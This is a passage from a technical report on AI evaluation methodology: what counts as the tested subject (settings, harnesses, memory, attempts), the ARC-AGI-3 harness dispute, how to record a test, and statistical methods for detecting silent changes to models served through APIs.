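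Sampling settings control how a model chooses its words. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature determines how often it draws an unlikely one. The same temperature can suit one model and make another erratic, so using it for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Most providers also let users set how much a model reasons before it answers, which can change its score greatly. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the highest of six reasoning settings and 17.5% at "low". It scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, so a higher setting did not always produce a higher score.

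Evaluators disagree about whether the reasoning effort setting is part of the subject. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots the settings as connected points for the same model, whereas *Agent Evaluation Reliability* counts two settings as two models. Either convention works as long as evaluators report the setting with the score. If someone quotes only the highest score as the model's, a customer who runs the model on "low" to save money may get worse results than that score suggests.

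The number of attempts can change a score without any change in the system. If the repair assistant has an independent 60% chance at each job every time it tries, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.6)^k

The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks in a reverse-engineering test "within four attempts". An assistant with an independent 60% chance of completing each job on each attempt would complete about 97% of jobs within four attempts. But an assistant that always completes the same 60 of 100 jobs and always fails the rest scores 60% whether it gets one attempt or four. A score over several attempts therefore needs the single-attempt score beside it.

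It also matters who picks the successful attempt. If the assistant drafts four repairs and submits the one it judges best, that selection is part of its work. If the evaluator marks all four and counts the job as done when any of them passes, she has made the selection, and a customer who can't recognise a good repair won't benefit from it.

Limits on time, tokens and money usually belong to the test, since the same limit can apply to everyone. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.) But each limit favours a different kind of subject. A time limit favours models run on fast computers. A token limit penalises a model that thinks at length, even if its tokens are cheap. Under a spending limit, a provider can improve its model's score by cutting its prices. A run with less reasoning can also cost more. In ARC Prize's standard tests of GPT-6 Astra,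 the run at the highest reasoning setting cost about $26,000, while the one without reasoning cost about $50,000. Of the six runs, only the one at the highest setting would have finished on a budget of $30,000.

For a claim about a system in use, a sensible rule is to include in the subject whatever comes with the system and exclude whatever the user supplies. If the company rents out the repair assistant's notes with the model, for example, the notes are part of the subject. A deadline that each customer sets is part of the test instead.

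### Taking the best result over configurations

Sometimes an evaluator does not want the score to depend on her choice of conditions at all. For such cases Dowe and Hernández-Orallo extend their proposal to keep the task fixed and vary the interface: the evaluator takes the best result that any setting produces. They write this as

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim τ→∞ Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

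- π is the subject.
- M is the class of tasks, including how often each task comes up.
- θ is one configuration, and Θ is the set of configurations that the evaluator considers.
- τ is the time that she spends testing. It differs from the time that the subject gets for one answer, which is part of θ.
- Υ is the result of an ordinary test of π on M, under configuration θ, after testing for time τ.
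- lim τ→∞ means the value that this result approaches as testing goes on and good and bad luck even out.
- max means that she keeps the value from the best configuration, and U is the final score.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo use "configuration" more narrowly than evaluators of AI agents do. Their configuration, θ, has two parts. The time configuration covers how long the subject can see the information and how long it has to respond. The resolution configuration covers how finely the information is divided, such as the number of dots on a screen. Ayumu, a chimpanzee, could remember where the numbers 1 to 9 were after seeing them for 60 milliseconds, while many people would struggle to catch even one. A memory test at that speed would rank Ayumu above those people, but a slower one might not.

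U is the highest average score across all the tasks that the subject can achieve under a single configuration. Suppose that half the repair jobs are easy and half are hard. Under configuration A, the assistant completes 90% of the easy jobs and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Under B, it completes 70% and 60%, or 65% overall, so U is 65%. Using A for the easy jobs and B for the hard ones would give 75%, but this requires identifying the hard jobs in advance. If the assistant identifies them, the evaluator should include that step in the test. If the evaluator identifies them herself, the score partly reflects her help.

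Nobody can try every configuration for an unlimited time, so Dowe and Hernández-Orallo turn the formula into a search. The evaluator picks a task, a configuration and a length of time, runs the test, adds the result to a history, and uses that history to choose the next test. She may try an easier task or another configuration after a poor result, and usually keeps the configuration and makes the task harder after a good one.

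### The price of a maximum

Users may never see a subject perform at its maximum, because they may not know which configuration achieves it or may be unable to afford that configuration. The company's assistant might complete 90 jobs if it had a day for each, but that doesn't help a customer who needs the repair within half an hour.

The score also depends on how hard somebody searched. Adding a configuration to Θ can raise U but never lower it, so a developer who tries 500 settings on its own model and five on a rival's has given its own model an advantage, even if it ran every test honestly. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo accept that their method tends to underestimate the subject, because the best configuration may be untried. An evaluator who searches more may find a better configuration, but she can't prove that she has reached the subject's limit.

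A finite number of runs also causes an error in the other direction. If six configurations each give the assistant an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each job, one run of 100 jobs under each will produce six scores scattered around 60, and the highest will average about 66. With 20 such configurations, it will average about 69. The limit in the formula removes this error because it assumes endless testing under each configuration. In practice, an evaluator can remove it by choosing the configuration on one set of jobs and measuring its score on another.

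Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warn that a long search may also train the subject. If it does, and the evaluator can't reset the subject before each trial, the result reflects both what it could already do and what it could learn.

Θ can include scaffolds and tools only if they meet the condition for a fair interface, which is that it adds nothing about the task. Showing a game as a picture instead of a string of characters meets this condition, even though people do much better with the picture, but a scaffold that contains a strategy for the game does not. Developers extend Θ to scaffolds and tools whenever they publish the best score they could get. If the scaffolds contain strategies, that score measures the best combination of a model and its engineers. It can reveal very little about the model itself, as the score of 97.1% followed by 0% shows.

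An evaluator who wants to know whether a system could help an attacker break into a network should use the best result over many configurations, since an attacker will also search for the configuration that works best. Failing to find a dangerous configuration is weaker evidence than finding one, and it means little unless the search was thorough. A buyer with a fixed setup should instead ask for the score under that setup.

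### One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It did so in a setup with a "provider adapter", and scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC Prize had explained the two setups in September, when GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model, scored 99.9% and 62.7%. The standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve a game, but the model has to choose what to write down in visible notes that it can carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's provider designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary.

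The 70.3% score is for GPT-6.2 Astra when it must use its own notes to pass on what it has worked out. The 100% score is for GPT-6.2 Astra together with OpenAI's system for keeping its reasoning. Neither score measures the weights alone, because in both cases something outside the weights stores what the model has worked out.

In July, Bigio and Sanders had drawn attention to the problem in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from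 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI argues that it trains and sells its models to work with their reasoning retained, so a test without it measures a system that few customers use. ARC Prize replies in effect that a truly general intelligence should manage with the minimal interface, and that a common interface allows a like-for-like comparison. They disagree about whether a model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves is part of the model. Including it seems natural, since human testers don't forget their plans after every move. But the software that preserves the reasoning belongs to the provider, and a customer who builds a product without it won't get the same results.

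The choice affects comparisons between companies. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. In ARC Prize's table of results, which prints one figure per row, GPT-6.2 is first with 100%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon with 97.46%. The gap between the Anthropic and Google models shrinks from 31 points to less than one. The table's scores are so close to the maximum that its ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

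The two published scores for GPT-6 Astra also come from different reasoning settings, because each is the best of six. The standard harness did best at "max" and the adapter at "high". At "high", the standard harness scored 54.8% and the adapter 99.9%, a gap of 45 points instead of the 37 between the published scores. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of the difference between settings may be due to chance, particularly for the adapter, whose six scores were all between 96.7% and 99.9%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the harnesses, which was at least 35 points at every setting.

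Testers who allow providers' features still need a limit. According to the blog Noqta, François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but permit general-purpose settings that are open to all users, as long as the report gives the settings and the cost. This is close to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's condition that an interface should add nothing about the task. His rule is harder to apply to general-purpose scaffolds from third parties. Strands Agents, which makes one, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's results. Outsiders can test only on the public games, which developers can study in advance, so the two figures probably come from different games. The higher score may be real, but it is a score for Opus 5 with that scaffold on those public games.

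### Isolating one part of the work

An evaluator can also define the subject narrowly and hold everything else constant. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) did this to test how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and a fixed coding agent carried them out, so differences in programming skill between the tested models could have little effect on the result.

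In this report's terms, the coding agent is part of the test. A model that designs good experiments but writes bad code would do well in TasteVal and might do poorly as an independent researcher. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ because the memory around the model changed, whereas TasteVal keeps the surroundings constant so that differences between models come from their research decisions. Some of the difference may still come from how models write instructions, since a model that happens to use the style the coding agent follows best would have an advantage.

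Even when the test subject is clearly defined, a test may not measure what its name suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that TasteVal may measure experimental design more than the broader "research taste". He also suspects that leaked information about the tasks may partly explain GPT-6.2 Astra's high score.

An evaluator also can't always combine the scores of separate parts into a score for the whole. Reynolds imagines a model that answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers who catch 99% of the invented citations in an application's drafts. Both figures could be accurate even if a fifth of the final memos omitted a decisive case, because the first doesn't measure the search for cases and the second covers only invented citations. Evaluators would have to test the complete system to learn how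 often it omits such cases.

### A record of the tested subject

Whatever the evaluator decides, she needs to write it down in enough detail that someone else could rebuild the subject, or at least notice that theirs is different. Suppose the company with the repair assistant repeats its third test, with the month of notes, five times. It wants to claim that a customer who rents the complete assistant can expect about 75 repairs out of 100, each within half an hour. That claim calls for the same running system, so nearly everything belongs to the subject. The record might look like this, with invented entries:

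| Item | Entry | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model file of 2 March, with its fingerprint | Subject |
| System instructions | Version 12, full text attached | Subject |
| Scaffold | Version 3.4, code attached | Subject |
| Tools | File editor and program runner, no web access | Subject |
| Memory | Snapshot of 30 April with 412 notes, restored before every job | Subject |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, reasoning effort "high" | Subject |
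| Computers | Type and number of processors, numerical precision | Subject |
| Drafts | Up to five per job; the assistant chooses one without seeing the marking | Subject |
| Human help | None | Subject |
| Submissions | One per job | Test |
| Limits | 30 minutes and 200,000 tokens per job; 21 of 500 attempts ran out of time | Test |
| Tasks | 100 unpublished jobs, drawn at random from customers' requests in one programming language | Test |
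| Marking | A repair counts if the program then passes a set of hidden checks | Test |
| Search | Six configurations tried on 40 other jobs, and this one chosen before the test | Test |
| Dates | 4 to 6 May | Test |
| Result | 75 jobs on average over five runs, with a range of 71 to 78 | Score |
| Cost | $310 per run at list prices | Score |

To make a claim about the model alone, the company would fill in the same rows but move everything in the upper part except the weights from "subject" to "test". Readers need the entries about failed attempts and the search for a configuration to tell whether a longer time limit would have helped and how much luck may have contributed to a maximum. These entries are easy to leave out because they don't describe the system.

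Reynolds proposes a shorter record with five fields: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The population has to be a rule for which cases qualify, since a label such as "legal tasks" could cover almost anything. The prompt is one of the conditions in his benchmark example, but when a law firm uses an application, he counts the prompts as part of the object, along with the database index and the lawyers' review. This flexibility is useful, but two records may list the same prompt in different fields, so a reader has to compare the complete records and not just the "object" fields.

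ARC Prize's testing policy covers many of the same items. For each new model, ARC Prize creates a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, and it promises that the file will declare any tools. It labels each ARC-AGI-3 score with the harness used, publishes its testing code and lets readers replay the games. It also promises to explain any reasoning level it leaves out, which helps readers see how many settings the best score was chosen from.

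The policy is weaker on repetition and limits. It rules out averaging over several runs, so readers can't estimate how much a score would vary by chance. It also caps a run at $10,000, but ARC Prize published costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone comparing that model with one held to the cap would need to know about the exception.

*Machine Psychometrics* proposes a versioned profile of how an agent behaves, including how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily users can sway it. The profile would add to the results in the record, but the record would still need to describe what the evaluator tested.

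The first entry is often the hardest to fill in. The company can fingerprint its model file because it has the file. ARC Prize tests commercial models through their providers' online services, so for those models its configuration file can include the name but not a fingerprint of the weights.

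## Checking that a system behind an interface has not changed

An evaluator usually tests a commercial model through an endpoint, a network address where the provider runs the model. She can send and receive text but can't inspect the weights or the computers. If she runs half of her tasks on Monday and the rest on Friday, she may have tested two different systems under the same name. Providers compress models to save money, retrain them to resist new attacks and move them to other machines, often without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered system instructions on three occasions in 2025. Two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

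The evaluator can still fingerprint everything on her own side, such as the scaffold and the saved notes. To check whatever the provider runs, she has to compare answers from different days and judge whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

### False alarms and missed changes

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so two different answers don't show that it has changed. An unchanged model should keep the same distribution of answers, meaning how likely each possible answer is. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used this to turn the question of whether a model has changed into a standard statistical problem. If P is Monday's distribution and Q is Friday's, the null hypothesis, the assumption the test is meant to refute, is that P = Q.

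The test can reject the null hypothesis when nothing has changed (a false alarm) or fail to reject it when something has (a missed change). Power is the chance of detecting a real change, so a test with 80% power misses one in five real changes. The evaluator chooses the false-alarm rate, commonly 5%, and the power then depends on the size of the change and the number of answers she collects.

Many of the methods use a permutation test to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator first measures the distance between Monday's and Friday's answers. She then shuffles all the answers together, splits them into two random groups and measures the distance again, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of the 1,000 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1.2%, and she rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

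Under this approach, a system counts as the same if it behaves the same. If the provider keeps the weights but changes the temperature, P and Q differ, and a good test should detect the difference. That suits an evaluator who counts the settings as part of the subject, but it will mislead one whose claim is only about the weights.

### Repeating a benchmark

The obvious check is to run the same benchmark at two different times. Chen, Cai and colleagues did this in *Did the Model Change?* (2021) for commercial services that recognise speech, facial emotions and the mood of a text. They tested 36 combinations of service and dataset in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of them, sometimes for the worse. Three of the four researchers later ran repeated benchmarks on ChatGPT.

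Changes of that size are hard to distinguish from luck unless the benchmark is very large. Suppose an endpoint's accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, and the evaluator wants 80% power at the 5% level. If she draws fresh, independent questions for each round, the number she needs per round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 6,300

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The product 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, the 2 accounts for chance variation in both rounds, and 0.02 is the fall she wants to detect. Using 78% for the variance of the second round raises the number of questions needed in each round to about 6,500. With only 100 questions in each round, accuracy would have to fall by about 16 points for her to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

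She can do better by asking the same questions both times. Only the questions that one round gets right and the other gets wrong then carry information about the change. *Long-video* tests face the same problem, and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the usual approximation for the smallest difference that a paired comparison can detect with 80% power:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

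Here n is the number of questions and d is the share on which the results of the two rounds differ. If they differ on 10%, about 2,000 questions are enough to detect a two-point fall. But an unchanged model's results can also differ between rounds. If it had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in each round, the results would differ on 32% of the questions, and the evaluator would again need 6,300 questions.

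Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, averaging cut the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of a paired comparison from about 4 points to between 1 and 2. However, every repeated answer costs money.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against treating questions that share a passage of text as independent. On one reading test, the true standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence, as if the test had only about a ninth as many questions. The paper also warns against lowering the temperature to make answers more repeatable, because this changes the model's behaviour. The evaluator would then be monitoring a configuration that her users may not run.

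Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, a project that monitored five models by benchmarking them four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it was costing $5 a day. Benchmarks are also poor at detecting compressed models, which score almost as well as the originals. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that if a provider doesn't disclose the temperature, an auditor can't tell whether a low score comes from a different model or a different setting.

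Even a precise score can stay the same when a system changes, as with the imaginary assistant that kept scoring 60 through 40 updates while the jobs it could complete changed. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend tracking which mistakes a system makes. When IBM's speech service lost 7 points on spoken digits, a major cause was that it had begun to transcribe "four" as "five".

### Comparing whole answers

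An evaluator who only wants to detect a change can compare the text of the answers without grading them, as Gao and colleagues do. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article that the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two systems.

They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If s is the average similarity for pairs of answers from the days in brackets, the distance between the days is

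D = s(Monday, Monday) + s(Friday, Friday) − 2 × s(Monday, Friday)

If nothing has changed, a Monday answer resembles a Friday answer as much as it resembles another Monday answer, and D is close to zero. Statisticians call this kind of distance a maximum mean discrepancy.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text, but it was much weaker against the mildest compression. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles, which suggests that an evaluator can choose prompts without guessing what the provider has changed.

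In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights, they could run the models themselves and compare each endpoint with the original model rather than with the endpoint's own earlier answers. Eleven endpoints differed from the original. One provider's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Without published weights, the best available reference is a set of answers saved earlier from the same endpoint. These can reveal a later change, but not whether the endpoint was serving the advertised model when they were saved.

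### Comparing features of the text

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduced each answer to a few numbers, such as its word count, its share of long words and how positive it sounded. They had five older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the results.

This test compares two distributions by the largest gap between their running totals. If 40% of Monday's texts and 46% of Friday's have fewer than 150 words, the gap at 150 words is 6 points. The test finds the length at which the gap is largest and calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least that large. Because it uses the whole distribution, it can detect a change that leaves the average length the same.

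Word count was one of the best features. Dima and colleagues also considered a model that changes while the evaluator is collecting answers. They simulated this by mixing texts from an OpenAI model and its successor. With 11,000 texts in each set, word count distinguished 97% of the time between sets whose mixtures differed by 3 percentage points. It failed completely when the difference was 2 points, but doubling the number of texts raised its success rate to 84%. These are large samples, and the two models wrote differently, whereas a lightly compressed model would probably write texts about as long as the original's.

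Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Dima and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten features would be tested at the 0.5% level.

### Tracking the probability of one token

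Some endpoints return the model's highest probabilities for the next token along with the text, usually as logarithms. These contain much more information than the chosen token. If the probability of "yes" falls from 70% to 68%, an evaluator needs thousands of answers to notice the change from the text alone, but may need only a few with the probabilities.

Chauvin and colleagues built their 2025 method on this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities that come with it. These vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, for numerical reasons, so the researchers repeat the request and average the values for each token. Their measure of change is

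S = (1/m) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

where m is the number of different tokens that appear, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

To compare methods, they made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's accuracy as the chance that a changed model produces a larger measured difference than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for one year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

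| Method | Accuracy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs cover one answer to each prompt every hour. A full laboratory test compared two sets of ten answers, so a monitor on this budget would need several hours of data to produce a result. The same group designed both the set of altered models and the winning method, which could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Many of the alterations were also much smaller than those for which Gao and colleagues built their test. Even so, a thousandfold difference in cost leaves plenty of room for error.

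Its main limitation is that it needs access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned them.

### Detecting a change without the probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), by a partly overlapping group, describes a method that needs few tokens and uses only the model's text output. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, a model should always write its most likely token, and for most prompts it gives the same one every time. For a border input, tiny numerical variations decide which of the two it writes each time. Even a slight change to the weights is likely to break the tie, after which the model gives one answer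 consistently.

The evaluator first tries many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. She samples each of the kept prompts 50 times as a reference. Later she sends five of them three times each and compares the answers with the reference. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model that chooses between two tokens with equal probability gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, which would look like a change in the model.

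On a wider set of altered models, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. The best text-only alternative cost $67 and reached 0.88. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, although some of these required extra spending on reasoning tokens. The method fails if a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the evaluator cannot see the first token. After a change, the evaluator may have to search for new border inputs, because the old ones may no longer produce ties.

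### What monitoring has found

The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues also provides the broadest field evidence. They checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They could not know when a provider had changed something, so they set a strict rule. They compared each run of 24 answers with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual level.

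They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, run by seven of the providers. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Publication fixes only the downloadable file, and each provider decides what to run under the model's name. The high share of open-weight models also partly reflects the choice of endpoints, since OpenAI, xAI and Azure together accounted for only 37 of the 189. The researchers detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but such a strict rule could have missed small ones.

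In June and July 2025, researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The evidence therefore shows large shifts in the output but not what caused them.

Other monitoring has produced a few confirmed cases. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm at the provider Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

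The 2025 study's rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a one-week evaluation of one endpoint would encounter a change about one time in sixty. The 2026 study's figures imply a rate nearly three times as high, on different endpoints and with a different rule. An evaluator who tests a dozen endpoints over a month should expect to encounter a change fairly often.

### Testing again and again

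A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. An evaluator who tests an unchanged endpoint every week for a year has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, and hourly tests would produce more than 400 false alarms on average. She needs a method that controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole period.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method known as testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the new answers differ from the old. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler can't expect to get richer, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The evaluator raises the alarm at $20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% even if she checks the total after every answer.

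Their version also lets the evaluator set a tolerance for small shifts, and the gambler profits only from shifts that exceed it. In experiments on toxic language, the test needed hundreds of prompts to detect models that had lost their safety training, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. However, it sends each new prompt to both the old model and the new one. An evaluator who can no longer reach the old model would need to have saved many of its answers.

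Leshin and colleagues apply a similar rule to fingerprints of an endpoint, each made from 800 short requests, and compare every new fingerprint with a baseline. In controlled trials, they detected a new model, a new version, different serving software and compression at the next fingerprint. A fall in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. After an alarm, their method adopts the latest fingerprint as its baseline. This helps count separate changes, but an evaluator should also keep the original baseline, because her old score was measured on the original system.

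### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider could save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model. An evaluator who sends ten requests would then have a 35% chance of getting no answers from the cheaper model. Even in a large sample, most answers would still come from the original model, which makes the difference harder to detect.

*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this case that requires a copy of the advertised model's weights. The auditor uses the weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's choice of temperature or system instructions tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising. The auditor removes this common shift by finding the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. Too many of them suggest that a second model wrote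 some of the answers.

With 200 requests, costing under 16 cents, the *API-TAIL* test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older methods, including an adapted version of Model Equality Testing, never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared them. But the *API-TAIL* test failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

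Its null hypothesis is broader than P = Q, since it counts any of a range of honest configurations as unchanged. This suits a customer who suspects fraud. It is less suitable for an evaluator whose subject includes the temperature and system instructions, because the test is designed to ignore changes that could invalidate her score.

### What an alarm and a silence can mean

A detected difference need not affect any ability. In one of the 37 cases from the 2025 study, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens into text. The size of a difference is also a poor predictor of how much abilities differ. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding test. Two systems that both fail nearly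 every task can be far apart because they fail in different ways.

A test that finds no change doesn't prove that the system is the same. The change may be too small to detect with that sample size, or may affect only prompts that the evaluator didn't use. A test based on one token can miss a change that makes long answers shorter. A provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send them to the old model, though it would risk its reputation. Mixing these prompts with ordinary requests makes them harder to recognise.

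Providers can also block a method without meaning to hide anything. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter. This ruled out one-token requests on OpenRouter, though they still worked on OpenAI's own service.

When a check finds no change, the evaluator can report the smallest change that the check had a good chance of detecting. For example, she could write that a paired test of 2,000 questions would probably have detected a two-point fall. Without such a figure, readers can't tell how large a change could have gone unnoticed.

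### When an alarm rings during an evaluation

To make an alarm much easier to handle, the evaluator should save a baseline before the first task, repeat a quick check throughout and record the time of every answer. She should also put the tasks in random order. If all the easy tasks come first and the endpoint changes halfway through, she can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of task difficulty.

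Suppose she has planned 1,000 repair jobs, 200 a day from Monday to Friday, with a check every evening. Tuesday's check is quiet and Wednesday's raises an alarm. A sensible response would be as follows:

1. Pause the evaluation and keep all the results.
2. Repeat the check with fresh answers against the original baseline. Adding a few more answers to the sample that caused the alarm is not an independent check.
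3. Look for a cause on her own side, such as an updated scaffold or an altered setting, then read the provider's changelog and ask its staff.
4. Estimate when the change happened. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the moment of change from the later moment of the alarm, and the delay can be long if the change is small. Here the 400 jobs from Monday and Tuesday probably belong to the old system, and Wednesday's 200 are uncertain.
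5. Decide what to do with the scores according to the claim that she set out to support.

If the claim is about a particular model, she shouldn't combine results from before and after the change. She may be able to finish the test on the old version, after checking that it matches the baseline. She could use a dated endpoint or, if the model is open-weight, run it on her own computers. If the old version is gone, she can report a score for it from the first 400 jobs, which are a random sample of the full set. At an accuracy of about 80%, that score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for all 1,000 jobs. She then has to run all 1,000 jobs on the new system to get its full score.

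If the claim is about the service customers received that week, changes included, she can keep all the results and report one average with the date of the change. That average may not predict the next week's results.

To find out whether the change affected ability, she can give the first 400 jobs to the new system and compare the results job by job. If the two systems disagree on 10% of the jobs, she has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 points. She could easily miss a smaller loss, so a result of "no significant difference" doesn't justify merging the two sets of scores.

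She should write down these rules and her criterion of identity before the evaluation begins. In the weights entry of the tested subject's record, she can then list the endpoint's name, the dates and results of the checks, and the smallest change the checks could reliably detect.

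## Running the same program on different hardware

Moving a program to another machine can change its score in two ways. The program may run faster or slower, and so finish more or less work before a time limit. Its arithmetic may also give slightly different results, because processors round numbers and don't all add them in the same order. The company's repair assistant went from 60 jobs to 66 when it moved to faster computers. If the change in arithmetic also made its answers slightly worse, the extra speed alone would have added more than six jobs.

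### Whether speed is part of ability

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence by how well it performs across a very wide range of environments, however long it takes to act. They were responding to definitions that include resource limits, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which describes intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time. They call such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is unavoidable, they argue, it constrains every agent anyway, and the definition needn't mention it. If it is avoidable, and somebody invents a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also say we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

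Legg and Hutter think efficiency, the amount of intelligence per unit of computing, is worth measuring. Their definition rewards one kind of quickness, since an agent that learns from a few observations scores better than one that needs thousands.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, question whether a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same results. They concede that dull agents would probably fail many hard problems even with unlimited time, which suggests that speed and intelligence are separate. Their main objection to ignoring time is that it makes intelligence look too easy to build. A program that tried every possible solution would count as intelligent, even if it needed longer than anyone could wait. They also think a system that finds a reasonable action quickly, and improves on it if it has time, is more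 adaptable than one that produces nothing until it finishes.

The objection about exhaustive search is a good one, but it supports limiting computation more than limiting clock time. A machine ten times faster runs the same search in the same number of steps, so the program is no cleverer. For a customer with a deadline, though, the faster copy can finish tasks in time that the slower one can't. An evaluator can therefore accept Legg and Hutter's view when describing the program and still include speed when describing the service.

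### The anytime test

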